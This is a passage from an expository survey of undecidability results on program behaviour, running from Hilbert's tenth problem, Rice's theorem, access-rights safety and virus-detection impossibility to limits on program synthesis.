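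But Q can prove 0 + 5 = 5 and carry out any other finite calculation. So if a program stops, Q proves that it stops. Since the axioms are true, Q never proves that a program stops when it in fact runs forever. An algorithm that decided which sentences Q proves would therefore solve the halting problem.

No consistent theory obtained by adding axioms to Q is decidable. Suppose T is such a theory and an algorithm decides which sentences T proves. Let d be a program that takes a program p and uses this algorithm to find out whether T proves "p, given p, returns 0". If T does, d returns 1, and otherwise d returns 0. If d returns 0 when run on itself, Q proves this by calculation, so T proves it too, and d should have returned 1. If d returns 1 when run on itself, Q proves that it does not return 0 (given a suitable formula for "returns"), so T, being consistent, does not prove that it does, and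 d should have returned 0. Both cases are impossible, so there is no such algorithm. The argument works even if some of T's axioms are false.

### Hilbert's tenth problem

Hilbert's question about polynomial equations was still open. A statement that an equation has a solution contains only "there exist" followed by one equation, and an algorithm might have been able to decide statements that simple. The proof that no algorithm can do so came only in 1970.

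The formula for "the program stops" is already close to this form. One can combine two equations into one, because "P = 0 and Q = 0" is the same as P² + Q² = 0, and "P = 0 or Q = 0" is the same as PQ = 0. An extra unknown turns an inequality into an equation. The obstacle is the phrase "for every i less than k", which requires each state to follow from the one before. Around 1950 Martin Davis showed that every semi-decidable set can be defined with only one such phrase, and conjectured that even that one was unnecessary. In 1961 Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson removed it, but their equations had unknowns in the exponents.

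It remained to express z = x^y by polynomial equations. Julia Robinson had shown that it would be enough to find one polynomial equation that ties two unknowns together so that one grows roughly exponentially with the other. The Pell equation comes close. For x² − 3y² = 1, the values of y are 1, 4, 15, 56 and so on, each nearly four times the last. But the equation only determines which numbers are on the list, and says nothing about 56 being the fourth. In January 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, who was 22 and lived in Leningrad, found polynomial equations that tie n to the 2n-th Fibonacci number, which completed the proof. (Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two, so they also grow exponentially.)

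The resulting theorem is that every semi-decidable set of whole numbers is the set of parameters for which some polynomial equation has a solution. In the next two examples, a is the parameter and x and y must be positive. For the composite numbers, which are products of two smaller numbers, the equation is a = (x + 1)(y + 1). For the positive numbers that aren't perfect squares, it is x² − ay² = 1, by Lagrange's theorem. Such equations also exist for the primes, for the numbers that encode the sentences provable in a given system, and for any other set whose members a program can list.

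One such set contains the numbers that encode a program together with an input on which it stops. There is therefore a single polynomial equation, with a parameter n, that has a solution exactly when n encodes such a pair. An algorithm that decided for every polynomial whether the equation-searching program stops would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

Incompleteness extends from programs to equations in the same way. For every sound proof system whose proofs an algorithm can check, some equation has no solution, but the system cannot prove that it has none.

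Hilbert's original question allowed negative numbers as solutions, but this makes no difference. Every positive whole number is 1 plus a sum of four squares, so one can replace each positive unknown with such an expression. Equations of degree at most 4 are enough, because introducing a new unknown for each product turns any equation into several of degree at most 2, and adding their squares combines these into one. In 1972, Carl Ludwig Siegel published an algorithm for single equations of degree 2. The theorem also has uses far from number theory. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the neural networks behind language models.

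### Weak specifications, strong programs

Linear arithmetic is decidable, but restricting specifications to it would not let a checker handle every program, because the program itself can do the multiplication. A program that can only add can still multiply x by y by setting z to 0 and then adding y to z x times. With loops like this, it can evaluate any polynomial and search for solutions to any polynomial equation. The specification that this search never stops contains no arithmetic.

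Bergstra and Tucker (1980), in *The field of algebraic numbers fails to possess even a nice sound*, made this precise with an even weaker language, whose only operations are 0 and "next number". For each fixed number of steps, a formula can express that a given program stops within that many steps, and with what results. One can therefore check the program on all inputs at once for one step, then two, then three, and so on, and a program that is not partially correct eventually fails. But no algorithm confirms all the partially correct programs. A program meets the specification "if it stops, then 0 = 1" exactly when it never stops, so such an algorithm, run alongside the program, would solve the halting problem. The difficulty comes from loops with no limit on their number of rounds. For certain restricted loops, Bergstra and Tucker cite a proof system that is sound and complete.

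The program can also be simple. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky showed that machines with only two counters can compute everything computable. Each counter holds a whole number, and the machine can add 1 to it, subtract 1 from it if it isn't 0, and choose its next instruction by whether it is 0.

The reason is easier to see with a machine that has more counters. The digits in a memory can be treated as one number. Adding a digit to the end means multiplying by 10 and adding the digit, which a loop can do with a spare counter. Dividing by 10 gives the last digit as the remainder. Three counters are therefore enough to imitate one of Turing's machines: one for the tape to the left of the current square, one for the rest of the tape and one for calculation.

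Minsky then packed the three numbers a, b and c into one, 2^a · 3^b · 5^c. The values 1, 2 and 0 become 2 · 9 = 18. Adding 1 to b means multiplying by 3, so the machine repeatedly takes 1 from its first counter and adds 3 to its second until the first is empty. This turns 18 into 54 = 2 · 27. To subtract 1 from b, the machine divides by 3, and b is 0 exactly when there is a remainder. The input has to be packed in the same way, and the machine is very slow, but neither matters to the question of whether it stops.

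So no algorithm can check every two-counter machine against the specification "never reaches its last instruction". An algorithm can do this for one-counter machines, because any long enough run returns to an earlier instruction, either with the counter at 0 both times or with the counter no lower and without having reached 0 in between. In both cases the machine then repeats the same instructions forever.

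### Real computers are finite

No actual computer has counters of unlimited size, so for actual computers the questions are decidable in principle. A computer with fixed memory and no outside input has finitely many states. To find out whether it halts, one can run it for as many steps as it has states. If it hasn't stopped by then, it has repeated a state and will never stop. Limiting every number to the same fixed number of bits isn't enough unless memory is fixed too. Turing's machines keep only one of finitely many symbols in each square, but they have an unlimited supply of squares.

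The trouble is that one kilobyte of memory, or 8,192 bits, has 2⁸¹⁹² states, which is about 10²⁴⁶⁶. A second kilobyte would be enough to count the steps, but at a billion steps a second the count could take about 10²⁴⁴⁹ years. Better methods can often skip most of the states, but no known method does so for every program.

Akshay, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Decision Lists for Polynomial Specifications over Integers*, studied this for deriving programs. One of their specifications requires a program that takes x and returns a y such that x² + y² is between 30 and 45, with x and y both between −5 and 5. They show that a suitable y exists exactly when x is at least 3 or at most −3. There are only 121 pairs to try in this example, but there would be 2¹²⁸ with two 64-bit numbers. They call the bounded problem "trivially computable", but prove that every algorithm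 for it takes exponential time in the worst case, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture. Their own algorithm avoids trying every pair in many practical cases, and solves the small example in under a second.

Fixed precision also changes which programs are correct. On many computers, 64-bit whole-number arithmetic discards every multiple of 2⁶⁴. If the program that searches for positive solutions of x² = 2y² uses this arithmetic, it stops when it reaches x = y = 2³², because x² and 2y² are both multiples of 2⁶⁴ and the computer stores both as 0. With unlimited numbers, the same program never stops, as the proof by smallest solution shows. At a billion pairs a second, the 64-bit version would take almost 600 years to reach x = y = 2³².

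## Why almost every question about program behaviour is undecidable (1943 to 1987)

If a program eventually stops, anyone can confirm this by running it long enough, but if it never stops, they may never find out. For some other questions about programs, there is no guarantee that either answer can ever be confirmed. Kleene's *Recursive Predicates and Quantifiers* (1943) showed how to rank such questions by their logical form.

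"Program e stops on input x" means "there exists a number t such that e stops on x within t steps". For any particular t, an algorithm can check whether e stops within t steps by running it on x for that long. Kleene's ranking counts how often "there exists" and "for all" alternate before the part of the statement that an algorithm can check. Two phrases of the same kind in a row count as one, because a single number can encode a pair. "There exist x and t such that e stops on x within t steps" therefore ranks no higher than halting on one input, and a machine can search for x and t together.

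In modern notation, a question with a single "there exists" is Σ1 and one with a single "for all" is Π1. A question that alternates once between the two phrases is Σ2 if it starts with "there exists" and Π2 if it starts with "for all", and each further alternation raises the level by one. Logicians call this ranking the arithmetical hierarchy. The entries below for correctness assume that an algorithm can tell whether a given output is right, as it can for sorting.

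| Question about program e | Form | Level | Can an algorithm confirm every "yes"? | Every "no"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it stop on input x? | there exists t | Σ1 | yes | no |
| Does it run forever on input x? | for all t | Π1 | no | yes |
| Is it partially correct? | for all x and t | Π1 | no | yes |
| Is it totally correct? | for all x there exists t | Π2 | no | no |
| Does it run forever on some input? | there exists x such that for all t | Σ2 | no | no |

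Safety properties, such as "never divides by zero", are also at Π1. If a program violates one, a machine that tries every input for more and more steps will eventually expose the failure. Machiry's *Undecidability of Program Properties* gives the example of a program that reads three numbers and crashes if a³ + b³ = c³. The program is meant to crash only if Fermat's Last Theorem is false, but the test as printed accepts 0, 1 and 1, so trying a few small inputs will crash it. If the test also required all three numbers to be positive, the program would never crash, but proving this requires proving Fermat's theorem for cubes.

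Total correctness is harder because a program can fail by running forever. Another of Machiry's programs takes a positive number n, halves it if it is even, replaces it by 3n + 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture is that the program stops for every n. No finite number of runs could prove the conjecture, and running the program might not refute it either, because we could detect an n that led back to itself but not one from which the numbers kept growing.

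No algorithm can confirm every program that stops on all inputs, or every program that fails to stop on some input. Both results follow from the halting problem. For the first, given any program e and input x, we can build a new program that, on input n, runs e on x for n steps, then stops if e is still running and loops forever if e has stopped. The new program stops on every input exactly when e never stops on x. An algorithm that could confirm every program that always stops could therefore also confirm every case where e never stops on x, and running it alongside e would solve the halting problem. For the second, we can build a program that ignores its input and runs e on x. This program fails to stop on some input exactly when e never stops on x, so an algorithm that could confirm every such failure would also solve the halting problem.

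A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable exactly when one algorithm can confirm every "yes" answer and another can confirm every "no" answer. Running the two side by side then settles any question in the class. Kleene's paper contains this theorem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* credits a version about sets of numbers to Emil Post (1944).

Total correctness would be undecidable even with a device that answered every halting question. One could go through the inputs, use the device to find out whether program e halts on each and, if it does, check the output. This would eventually find any failure, but it would never confirm that e is correct. Whether a correct program exists at all is an even harder question, which Kim places at Σ3. The levels never end, because Kleene proved by a diagonal argument that each one contains questions that no lower level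 can express.

Kleene also used the ranking to give a short proof of Gödel's theorem. "This statement has a proof" is Σ1, because it means that some text exists that the proof checker accepts. "This program never stops" is not Σ1, so no proof system can prove exactly the true statements of that form. This holds even if the checker may run forever on wrong proofs, because "there exist a proof and a number of steps after which the checker accepts it" is still Σ1. Kleene pointed out that even if an omniscient number theorist revealed a correct system to us, "telling us how it works without telling us why", that system would be incomplete too.

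### Rice's theorem

So far each undecidable question has needed its own reduction. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a theorem that covers a huge number of such questions at once. Rice stated it for the sets of numbers that programs can list. The usual modern version is about what a program computes, meaning which inputs make it run forever and what it outputs on the rest.

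A property is about what a program computes if any two programs that compute the same thing either both have it or both lack it. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem is that, for any non-trivial property of this kind, no algorithm can determine whether each program has it.

The earlier reduction for "returns 1 on every input" also works for "sorts every list correctly". For any program e and input x, let t be the program that runs e on x and then sorts its own input by insertion sort. Then t sorts every list correctly exactly when e stops on x.

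The general proof replaces insertion sort with any program that has the property in question. Let P be any non-trivial property of program behaviour, and let v be a program that runs forever on every input. Suppose first that v lacks P. Because P is non-trivial, some program a has it. Let t be the program that runs e on x and then runs a on t's own input. If e stops on x, t computes the same thing as a, so it has P. If e doesn't stop on x, t computes the same thing as v, so it lacks P. An algorithm that decided whether t has P would therefore decide whether e stops on x. If v has P instead, the same argument applies to the property of lacking P, and an algorithm that decides either property also decides the other.

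It follows that no algorithm can tell whether two given programs compute the same thing. If one could, it could also recognise all sorting programs by comparing each program with insertion sort.

Rice also considered which properties an algorithm can at least confirm. "Returns 1 on input 5" is one, because a single run establishes it. Rice conjectured that whenever a program has a confirmable property, some finite part of its behaviour establishes it, and other logicians later proved this. "Sorts every list correctly" is not confirmable, because no finite collection of results establishes it.

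### What Rice's theorem leaves open

The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop, which an algorithm can answer by reading the text. It also does not cover running time or memory use, because two programs can compute the same thing at different speeds. An algorithm can decide whether a program stops on input 5 within a thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps.

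A question that Rice's theorem doesn't cover can still be undecidable. One example is whether a program's running time on inputs of length n grows at most in proportion to n². Given a program e and an input x, one can write a new program that runs e on x for n steps. If e is still running, the new program stops; otherwise it runs for another n³ steps. The new program stays within the limit exactly when e never stops on x.

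The proof also depends on being able to write the program t for every e, which a restricted language may not allow. For programs that have no loops and can only add and compare, questions about what they compute become statements of linear arithmetic, which are decidable. A less severe restriction allows loops but requires each one to fix its number of rounds before it starts. Every program then stops, so running it shows what it returns on input 5. But it is still undecidable whether such a program returns 1 on every input, because the earlier proof for programs that always stop needs only loops of this kind. Rice showed that every non-trivial property of the set of values a program returns also remains undecidable under this restriction.

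An algorithm may also answer "don't know". Kleene allowed for this in 1943 with a third answer, meaning that no conclusion follows. Such an algorithm can be designed to always stop and never give a wrong "yes" or "no". Rice's theorem implies only that it must sometimes answer "don't know", and it can always be improved by adding the right answer for another program. Many practical analysis tools work in roughly this way. Rice also noted that there will be "special methods for particular functions".

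### Access rights

In the 1970s the same limit appeared in computer security, in a problem that does not seem to be about programs. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, described a system's access rights by a table with a row for each subject, such as a user's process, and a column for each object, which can be a file or another subject. Each cell lists rights such as "read" or "own". A command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a fixed series of operations, which can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. In their example, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and gives Joe the right to execute Code and read Data.

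Before giving Joe a right, Sam may want to know whether it could spread to others. Harrison and colleagues call a table safe for a right if no sequence of commands can enter that right into a cell that didn't already contain it. For this test to be useful, Sam and anyone Sam trusts not to pass the right on must first be removed from the table. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every table and every set of commands.

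The commands contain no loops and no arithmetic, but they can imitate a Turing machine because users can repeat them in any order and the table can grow without limit. Each square of the tape becomes a subject that owns the next one. The symbol in a square becomes a right that the subject has over itself, and the subject at the machine's current position has another right that represents the machine's state. Each rule of the machine becomes one or two commands, and a command creates a new subject when the machine needs a new square. The right that represents the final state then leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. Imitating a universal machine in this way gives a single fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can decide which starting tables are safe.

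Safety is decidable if every command consists of a single operation. A command can then create a subject or give it a right, but not both, so all new subjects look alike and one is as useful as many. This limits the length of the shortest sequence of commands that leaks a right, so an algorithm can try every sequence up to that length.

The original proof contains a mistake, and Tripunitara and Li found in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that several textbooks repeat it. The proof ignores commands that delete something, on the grounds that they can't contribute to a leak. But under the 1976 definition, deleting a right and then entering it again in the same cell counts as a leak. Tripunitara and Li corrected the proof, so safety is still decidable in this case. They argue that a leak should instead mean that a right appears where it was absent at the start, and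 they prove that safety in this sense is also undecidable in general.

Harrison and colleagues admitted that systems with one operation per command are not very realistic. In their model of Unix, even creating a file takes two operations. Banning the creation of subjects and objects also makes safety decidable, because there are then only finitely many possible tables, but deciding it probably takes exponential time. The same year, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in which an algorithm can decide security in time proportional to the system's size.

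### Viruses

A computer virus spreads with the rights of whoever runs an infected program, so it can spread without any right leaking. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Cohen's first virus took eight hours to write, in November 1983. In each of five authorised attacks on a Unix system, it gained all system rights in under an hour.

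Cohen argued that no program can detect all viruses. If a program D could always determine correctly whether a given program is a virus, someone could write a program C that runs D on C's own text and infects other programs only if D outputs "not a virus". If D outputs "virus", C infects nothing and so is not a virus. If D outputs "not a virus", C infects other programs and so is one. D is wrong in both cases.

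C can use its own text, though this may seem circular, because Kleene proved in 1938 that programs can do so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. For any program p with two inputs, let p* be the program that takes one input y and runs p on p and y. Now write a program r that, given p and y, computes the text of p* and then uses it in any way we choose. The program r* runs r on r and y, so it computes the text of r*, which is its own text.

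The word "can" in Cohen's definition causes more trouble. If a program counts as a virus merely because it contains a routine for infecting others, D can correctly answer "virus" for C even though the routine never runs. The argument works only if a virus must actually infect other programs when run. It also assumes that running D doesn't itself infect anything and that C can reach an uninfected program. The proof is valid under these assumptions.

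Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, gives a proof in which the program doesn't need its own text. The proof turns any program P into a new program that runs P and then infects a file. The new program must be a virus exactly when P stops, so Evans first changes P to write only to a temporary copy of the file system. Otherwise, P could infect files itself and then run forever. Machiry's proof that no algorithm detects all array errors leaves the same gap open. Its constructed program runs an arbitrary program and then makes a deliberate array error, but the proof does not rule out that the arbitrary program makes one of its own.

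Cohen at one point calls the problem of proving programs correct "NP-complete", which greatly understates its difficulty. NP-complete problems are decidable, though probably slow to solve, whereas total correctness is undecidable, at level Π2 of the arithmetical hierarchy.

The program C defeats only the detector it was written for, and another detector can catch C by having it on a list. Cohen accepted that any particular virus can be detected by some scheme. One of the sample viruses puts the line 1234567 at the start of every infected file, so checking for that line catches it until someone changes the line to 123456. A list is not enough for a virus that keeps changing. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) treats the existence of undetectable viruses as a separate result from Cohen's. It concerns a virus that can evolve into forms containing any given detector,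 where each form spreads only if the detector inside it fails to recognise it. Every detector then either misses some form of the virus or raises a false alarm.

A system can prevent infection without detecting viruses. Cohen pointed out that a virus cannot spread between users who share nothing, or on a system where nobody can alter programs. For example, a mail system that can only display files cannot infect them. Cohen thought such restrictions might be practical for mail and fixed databases, but not for people who write software.

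## Deriving programs from specifications (1957 to 2024)

One can try to derive a program from its specification, so that it is correct by construction, instead of writing it first and then trying to prove it correct. In 1957, at a summer institute on logic at Cornell University, Alonzo Church asked whether a machine could derive electronic circuits from their specifications. His talk appeared in print as *Applications of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis* (Church, 1960).

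### Circuits that answer at every tick

A circuit of this kind runs forever. At each clock tick it receives an input and must produce an output before the next input arrives. Its memory is fixed in size, so it has finitely many states. Thomas states the problem as finding a finite-state procedure that turns any input sequence into an output sequence, letter by letter, so that the two sequences together satisfy the specification.

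A specification is realizable if at least one program, or in this case one circuit, satisfies it. The specification "the output at each tick equals the input at the next tick" is not realizable. Every input sequence has exactly one correct output sequence, but a circuit would have to produce each output one tick before receiving the input it must match.

Büchi and Landweber (1969), in *Solving sequential conditions by finite-state strategies*, solved Church's problem for a logic without arithmetic. Its statements can refer to ticks, sets of ticks and the tick after a given one, but cannot express addition or multiplication. Thomas presents the solution as a game. One player chooses the inputs, the other chooses the outputs, and the second player wins if the two sequences satisfy the specification. For every specification in this logic, an algorithm decides whether the second player can always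 win and, if so, constructs a finite-state machine whose outputs always win.

Suppose an input of 1 is a request and an output of 1 is a grant. The specification has two rules: grant every request at the same tick, and never grant at two ticks in a row. Only the previous output affects what may happen next, so the game has two positions. If the previous output was 1, the circuit loses if a request arrives, because granting it breaks the second rule and refusing it breaks the first. If the previous output was 0, the circuit must grant any request that arrives, and it then loses if another arrives at the next tick. The circuit can be made to lose from either position, so the specification is unrealizable. If the first rule allows a delay of one tick, the circuit can always win by granting each request at once unless it granted at the previous tick, in which case it waits one tick.

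For rules like these, the algorithm marks lost positions until it finds no new ones, which must happen because there are only finitely many positions. A rule such as "grant every request eventually" is harder because no finite part of the game can break it, and the winner depends on which positions keep recurring. The circuit may then need memory, for example to alternate between two moves from the same position. Büchi and Landweber proved that finite memory is always enough.

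The logic can express that one tick comes right after another, but not that one tick's number is twice another's. Raphael Robinson showed in 1958 that if doubling is added, no algorithm can even decide whether the logic's statements are true.

In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner studied the same problem for temporal logic, which expresses such rules with words like "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". They found that any algorithm for deriving a single component takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. In 1990 they proved that the problem is undecidable for two components that each receive inputs the other cannot see.

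Their proof uses each component as a check on the other. A Turing machine's configuration consists of its tape, current position and state at one moment. For any given machine, each component is supposed to print the successive configurations, one per signal, beginning with the first. The specification requires the first configuration to be right. It also requires that if one component receives its first signal alone, and both receive every later signal together, the one ahead prints the configuration that follows the other's. Temporal logic can express this because a step changes the tape only near the current position. A component has no way to detect whether the other is one step behind it, so it must print the correct second configuration, then the correct third, and so on. If the specification also requires the components to print a configuration with a final state eventually, it is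 realizable exactly when the Turing machine halts.

### Programs from proofs

Programs that compute with whole numbers of any size have infinitely many states, so the game on a finite set of positions can't be used to derive them. In the late 1960s, researchers instead had a machine prove that every input has a correct output, then extracted a program from the proof. Cordell Green did this in 1969 with an automatic theorem prover, producing a simple sorting program among others.

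The statement "for every n there is an m such that n = 2m or n = 2m + 1" can be proved by induction. For n = 0, m = 0 works. If n = 2m, then n + 1 = 2m + 1, so the same m works for n + 1. If n = 2m + 1, then n + 1 = 2(m + 1), so m + 1 works. This proof is already a program for halving a number and rounding down. To halve 0, it returns 0. To halve n + 1, it halves n to get m, then returns m if n = 2m and m + 1 otherwise. The induction becomes a recursive call, where the program uses itself on a smaller input, and the two cases become a conditional.

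Manna and Waldinger (1979), in *Synthesis*, described a system called DEDALUS that works similarly. It uses over a hundred rules to transform the specification step by step into a program in a LISP-like language. One rule introduces conditionals and another introduces recursive calls. As the system forms each recursive call, it ensures that the program will still terminate.

The same year, Sato (1979) showed in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Program Synthesis* how to turn proofs into programs. If a proof in a certain formal system shows that every x has a z satisfying the specification, one can construct from it a program that always stops and returns such a z, along with a proof that the program is correct. The system extends Heyting arithmetic, which has the usual axioms about whole numbers but does not assume that every statement is either true or false.

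The absence of this assumption matters because proofs that use it may not yield programs. For example, the assumption gives a short proof that for every program e there is a number y that equals 1 if e stops and 0 otherwise: either e stops, and y = 1 works, or it does not, and y = 0 works. But the proof contains no method for choosing between 1 and 0, so one cannot extract a program from it.

Because Sato's programs always stop, the method cannot cover every realizable specification. A machine can list all the programs in Sato's language and run them. An ordinary program can therefore meet the specification "given n, output one more than the nth program outputs on n" by running the nth program on n and adding 1. No program in Sato's language can meet it, because if that program were kth in the list, its output on k would have to be one more than itself.

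### Why no synthesiser is reliable

A more powerful language would avoid this failure, but no method of deriving programs works for every realizable specification. A synthesiser is reliable if it eventually returns a totally correct program for any realizable specification. On unrealizable specifications it may do anything, including run forever.

For each program e, take the specification "on every input, output 1 if e stops on input 0, and otherwise output 0". One can write it in arithmetic, using the formula Stops(e, x) and y for the output:

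(Stops(e, 0) and y = 1) or (not Stops(e, 0) and y = 0).

This specification is always realizable, because either the program that outputs 1 or the program that outputs 0 meets it. A reliable synthesiser would therefore return a totally correct program p. We could run p on any input, and it would output 1 if e stops and 0 if it doesn't. Doing this for every e would solve the halting problem, so no synthesiser is reliable.

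In each case one of two one-line programs is correct, and the only difficulty is choosing between them, so the proof does not depend on the synthesiser having to search through long or complicated programs. Knowing beforehand that a correct program exists does not help. The theorem does require total correctness, because a program that loops forever is partially correct for every specification.

A small change gives a specification that no program satisfies: "given any program e as input, output 1 if e stops on input 0, and otherwise output 0". Each input still has exactly one right output. But a single program now has to handle every e, which would mean solving the halting problem. The program receives the complete text of e, so it has all the relevant information, unlike the circuit that needs its next input in advance.

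### When an algorithm can recognise a correct output

For those specifications, no algorithm can confirm every case in which 0 is the correct output. For sorting and many other tasks, checking whether an output is correct is easy. The same method then works for each of these tasks. The program tries all possible outputs in order and returns the first one that is correct for the input.

This search program is totally correct whenever any program is, because if some program always returns a correct output, then every input has one, and the search will find it. The search works even if an algorithm can only confirm correct outputs and may run forever on incorrect ones, because it can test more and more outputs for more and more steps. A synthesiser for such specifications only has to insert the specification into the search.

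The resulting programs can be extremely slow. Sorting twenty different numbers by trying their possible orders could take 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, attempts. Researchers working on practical synthesis therefore mostly look for faster programs, or for programs in a more restricted language.

No algorithm can decide for every specification whether a correct program exists, either. Consider the specification "given a whole number k that does not leave remainder 4 or 5 on division by 9, output three integers whose cubes add up to k". A program that tries every triple of integers in turn meets it if every such k is a sum of three cubes, which Heath-Brown's conjecture implies. Otherwise no program meets it. More generally, for any program e, some program meets the specification "given x, output a number of steps within which e stops on x" exactly when e stops on every input. Whether e stops on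 every input is a question at level Π2 of the arithmetical hierarchy, one level above the halting problem.

If some inputs have no correct output, one might settle for a program that handles the rest. The search program does this, but it runs forever on the other inputs. Akshay and colleagues want a program together with an exact condition describing which inputs have a correct output. They note that this problem is undecidable for polynomial specifications over unlimited whole numbers, because of the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, whereas Tarski's method makes it computable over the real numbers.

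### How hard it is to tell whether a program exists

A user may want more than correct outputs, for example a program of at most a hundred lines. The specification then refers to the program's own text, and the search program may no longer satisfy it. Kim studied specifications that an algorithm can check given the program, the input and the output. Such a specification is realizable if there exists a program such that for every input there exists a completed run whose result meets the specification. This definition switches between "there exists" and "for every" twice, starting with "there exists", so whether a specification is realizable is a Σ3 question.

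Kim proved that the problem is Σ3-complete, meaning that every other Σ3 question reduces to it. (This use of "complete" is unrelated to complete proof systems.) The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a given program g halts on all but finitely many inputs, which was already known to be Σ3-complete. This is equivalent to deciding whether there exists a number c such that for every input y greater than c there exists a completed run of g on y.

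To reduce this problem to synthesis, Kim uses a specification that requires a program with two parts. The first part prints its own text, and the number encoding that text serves as c. For every input above c, the second part must produce a completed run of g on that input. If g stops on all inputs beyond some bound, such a program exists, because infinitely many programs print their own text, so some of them have numbers above the bound. Conversely, any program that meets the specification gives a number beyond which g always stops.

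A simpler reduction needs no self-printing programs. For a given program g, the specification allows only candidates of the form "if y is greater than c, run g(y)", one for each c, and requires them to stop on every input y. It still refers to the program's text, but only to require this form. A candidate stops at once when y is at most c, so it meets the specification exactly when g stops on every input greater than c. Some candidate therefore meets the specification exactly when g fails to stop on only finitely many inputs.

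A device that could always tell whether a program is totally correct would let a search through all programs find a correct one whenever one exists. Kim points out that even with this device, no algorithm could recognise every unrealizable specification. If one could, running it alongside the search would decide whether any specification is realizable, and that problem would not be Σ3-complete.

Smaller changes to the problem lower its level in the arithmetical hierarchy. Kim places the problem at Π2 when the specification cannot refer to the program's text and any program in a general-purpose language is allowed, because the search program is available again.

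If the program has to be correct only on a finite list of examples, the problem is at level Σ1, because a machine can run every program on all the examples for more and more steps until one succeeds. The problem is still undecidable, because with the single example x, the specification "output a number of steps within which program e stops on x" is realizable exactly when e stops on x.

Kim classifies the problem as Σ2 for languages without loops, and more generally for languages in which an algorithm can always compute a program's result. Every run finishes in these languages, so the question is only whether some program is right for every input. The lower bound uses the problem of whether g stops on only finitely many inputs, and its candidate programs are constants c. Kim's formula as printed has a gap, because it lets g run for only c steps and the constant 0 therefore always satisfies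 it. The proof works if the step limit t is part of the input and the specification requires that either y is less than c or g does not stop on y within t steps. A constant that satisfies this specification exists exactly when g stops on only finitely many inputs.

### Learning from counterexamples

Many practical synthesisers use counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which starts with a few examples and alternates between two steps. The first step finds a program that is correct on all the examples so far. The second searches for an input on which this program fails and, if it finds one, adds it to the examples. If there is no such input, the program is correct.

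Suppose the task is to compute the larger of x and y, and the first example is (0, 1). The program "return y" is correct on it but fails on (1, 0). "Return 1" is correct on both and fails on (0, 0). "Return x + y" is correct on all three but fails on (1, 1). The next proposal might be "if x is at most y, return y, otherwise return x", which has no counterexample.

If the first part always proposes the shortest suitable program, and both parts always finish, the method finds a correct program whenever one exists. This is because each counterexample rules out at least the current proposal but never a correct program, and only finitely many programs come before the first correct one. If none exists, the method may run forever.

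Kim gives an example of this from *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (Hu, Cyphert and colleagues, 2020). The program starts with x = 0 and some value of y, and must finish with x equal to y. It can set x to a constant and test whether y equals a constant, but it cannot copy y into x. For the examples y = 1 and y = 2, the program "if y = 1, set x to 1; if y = 2, set x to 2" is correct. But if C is the largest constant in a program, x can never become C + 1, so the program fails when y is C + 1. If that value is added as an example, a longer program works for all the examples but fails for another value of y, and this repeats without end.

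This loop would continue even with perfect searches for programs and counterexamples. Kim presents the example as a weakness in how the method generalises from examples. But no correct program exists, so the method's failure here is that it does not recognise the specification as unrealizable.

### Restricting the candidates

In syntax-guided synthesis, the user supplies a specification and a grammar that describes which expressions may serve as the program. Researchers introduced this common format in 2013, partly hoping that a smaller set of candidates would make the search easier. *What's Decidable about Syntax-Guided Synthesis?* (Caulfield, Rabe and colleagues, 2015) investigated which kinds of specification and grammar allow an algorithm to decide whether a solution exists.

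| What the specification is about | Tree grammars | Context-free grammars |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many values | decidable | undecidable |
| Strings of bits that can be joined together | undecidable | undecidable |
| Arrays | undecidable | undecidable |
| Functions with no fixed meaning | undecidable | undecidable |
| The same, in a restricted form | decidable | open |

A tree grammar builds every expression out of complete smaller expressions. If there are only finitely many values, such as "true" and "false", there are only finitely many functions from inputs to outputs. An algorithm can therefore collect the functions that each part of the grammar can produce, combining those it already has until it finds no new ones. This method does not work for context-free grammars, because they produce strings whose pieces need not be complete expressions.

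For strings of bits, Caulfield and colleagues reduce a known undecidable problem, whether two context-free grammars have any string in common. Encode the letters as bits, and let the candidates be all equations "u = v", where the first grammar produces u and the second produces v. If the specification requires a true equation, a solution exists exactly when the grammars share a string. (The specification printed in the paper requires a false equation, which must be a slip.)

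If the grammar allows every function from a fixed number of input bits to a fixed number of output bits, the problem is decidable, because an algorithm can try them all. For two 8-bit inputs and an 8-bit output, the number of functions has 157,827 digits. Caulfield and colleagues observe that this contradicts the idea that a grammar makes the task easier by reducing the candidates. A grammar can exclude most of the functions and still allow infinitely many expressions, and there is no general way to tell which functions remain.

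In the table's last two rows, a specification must hold whatever the functions mean, so one can rely only on equal arguments giving equal results. The question in the cell marked "open" still seems to be unresolved. The paper also leaves open whether the problem in the row above becomes decidable if the grammar has no conditionals. Krogmeier, Mathur and colleagues (2019) came close to answering this in *Decidable Synthesis of Programs with Uninterpreted Functions*, where they proved that synthesis is undecidable even for programs without conditionals or loops. However, their programs can store several values, which a single expression cannot.

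The same paper contains a decidable case that includes loops of unlimited length. The programs must be "coherent", which roughly means that they never compute a function twice on the same arguments and make any assumptions of equality early. One example is a program that searches a linked list for a key, with two gaps for the algorithm to fill. It can set the answer to "no" in the first gap and, in the second, change it to "yes" if the current item has the key. The algorithm can also report that no way of filling the gaps is correct. It takes time doubly exponential in the number of variables, and no algorithm can do fundamentally better.

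### Linear expressions

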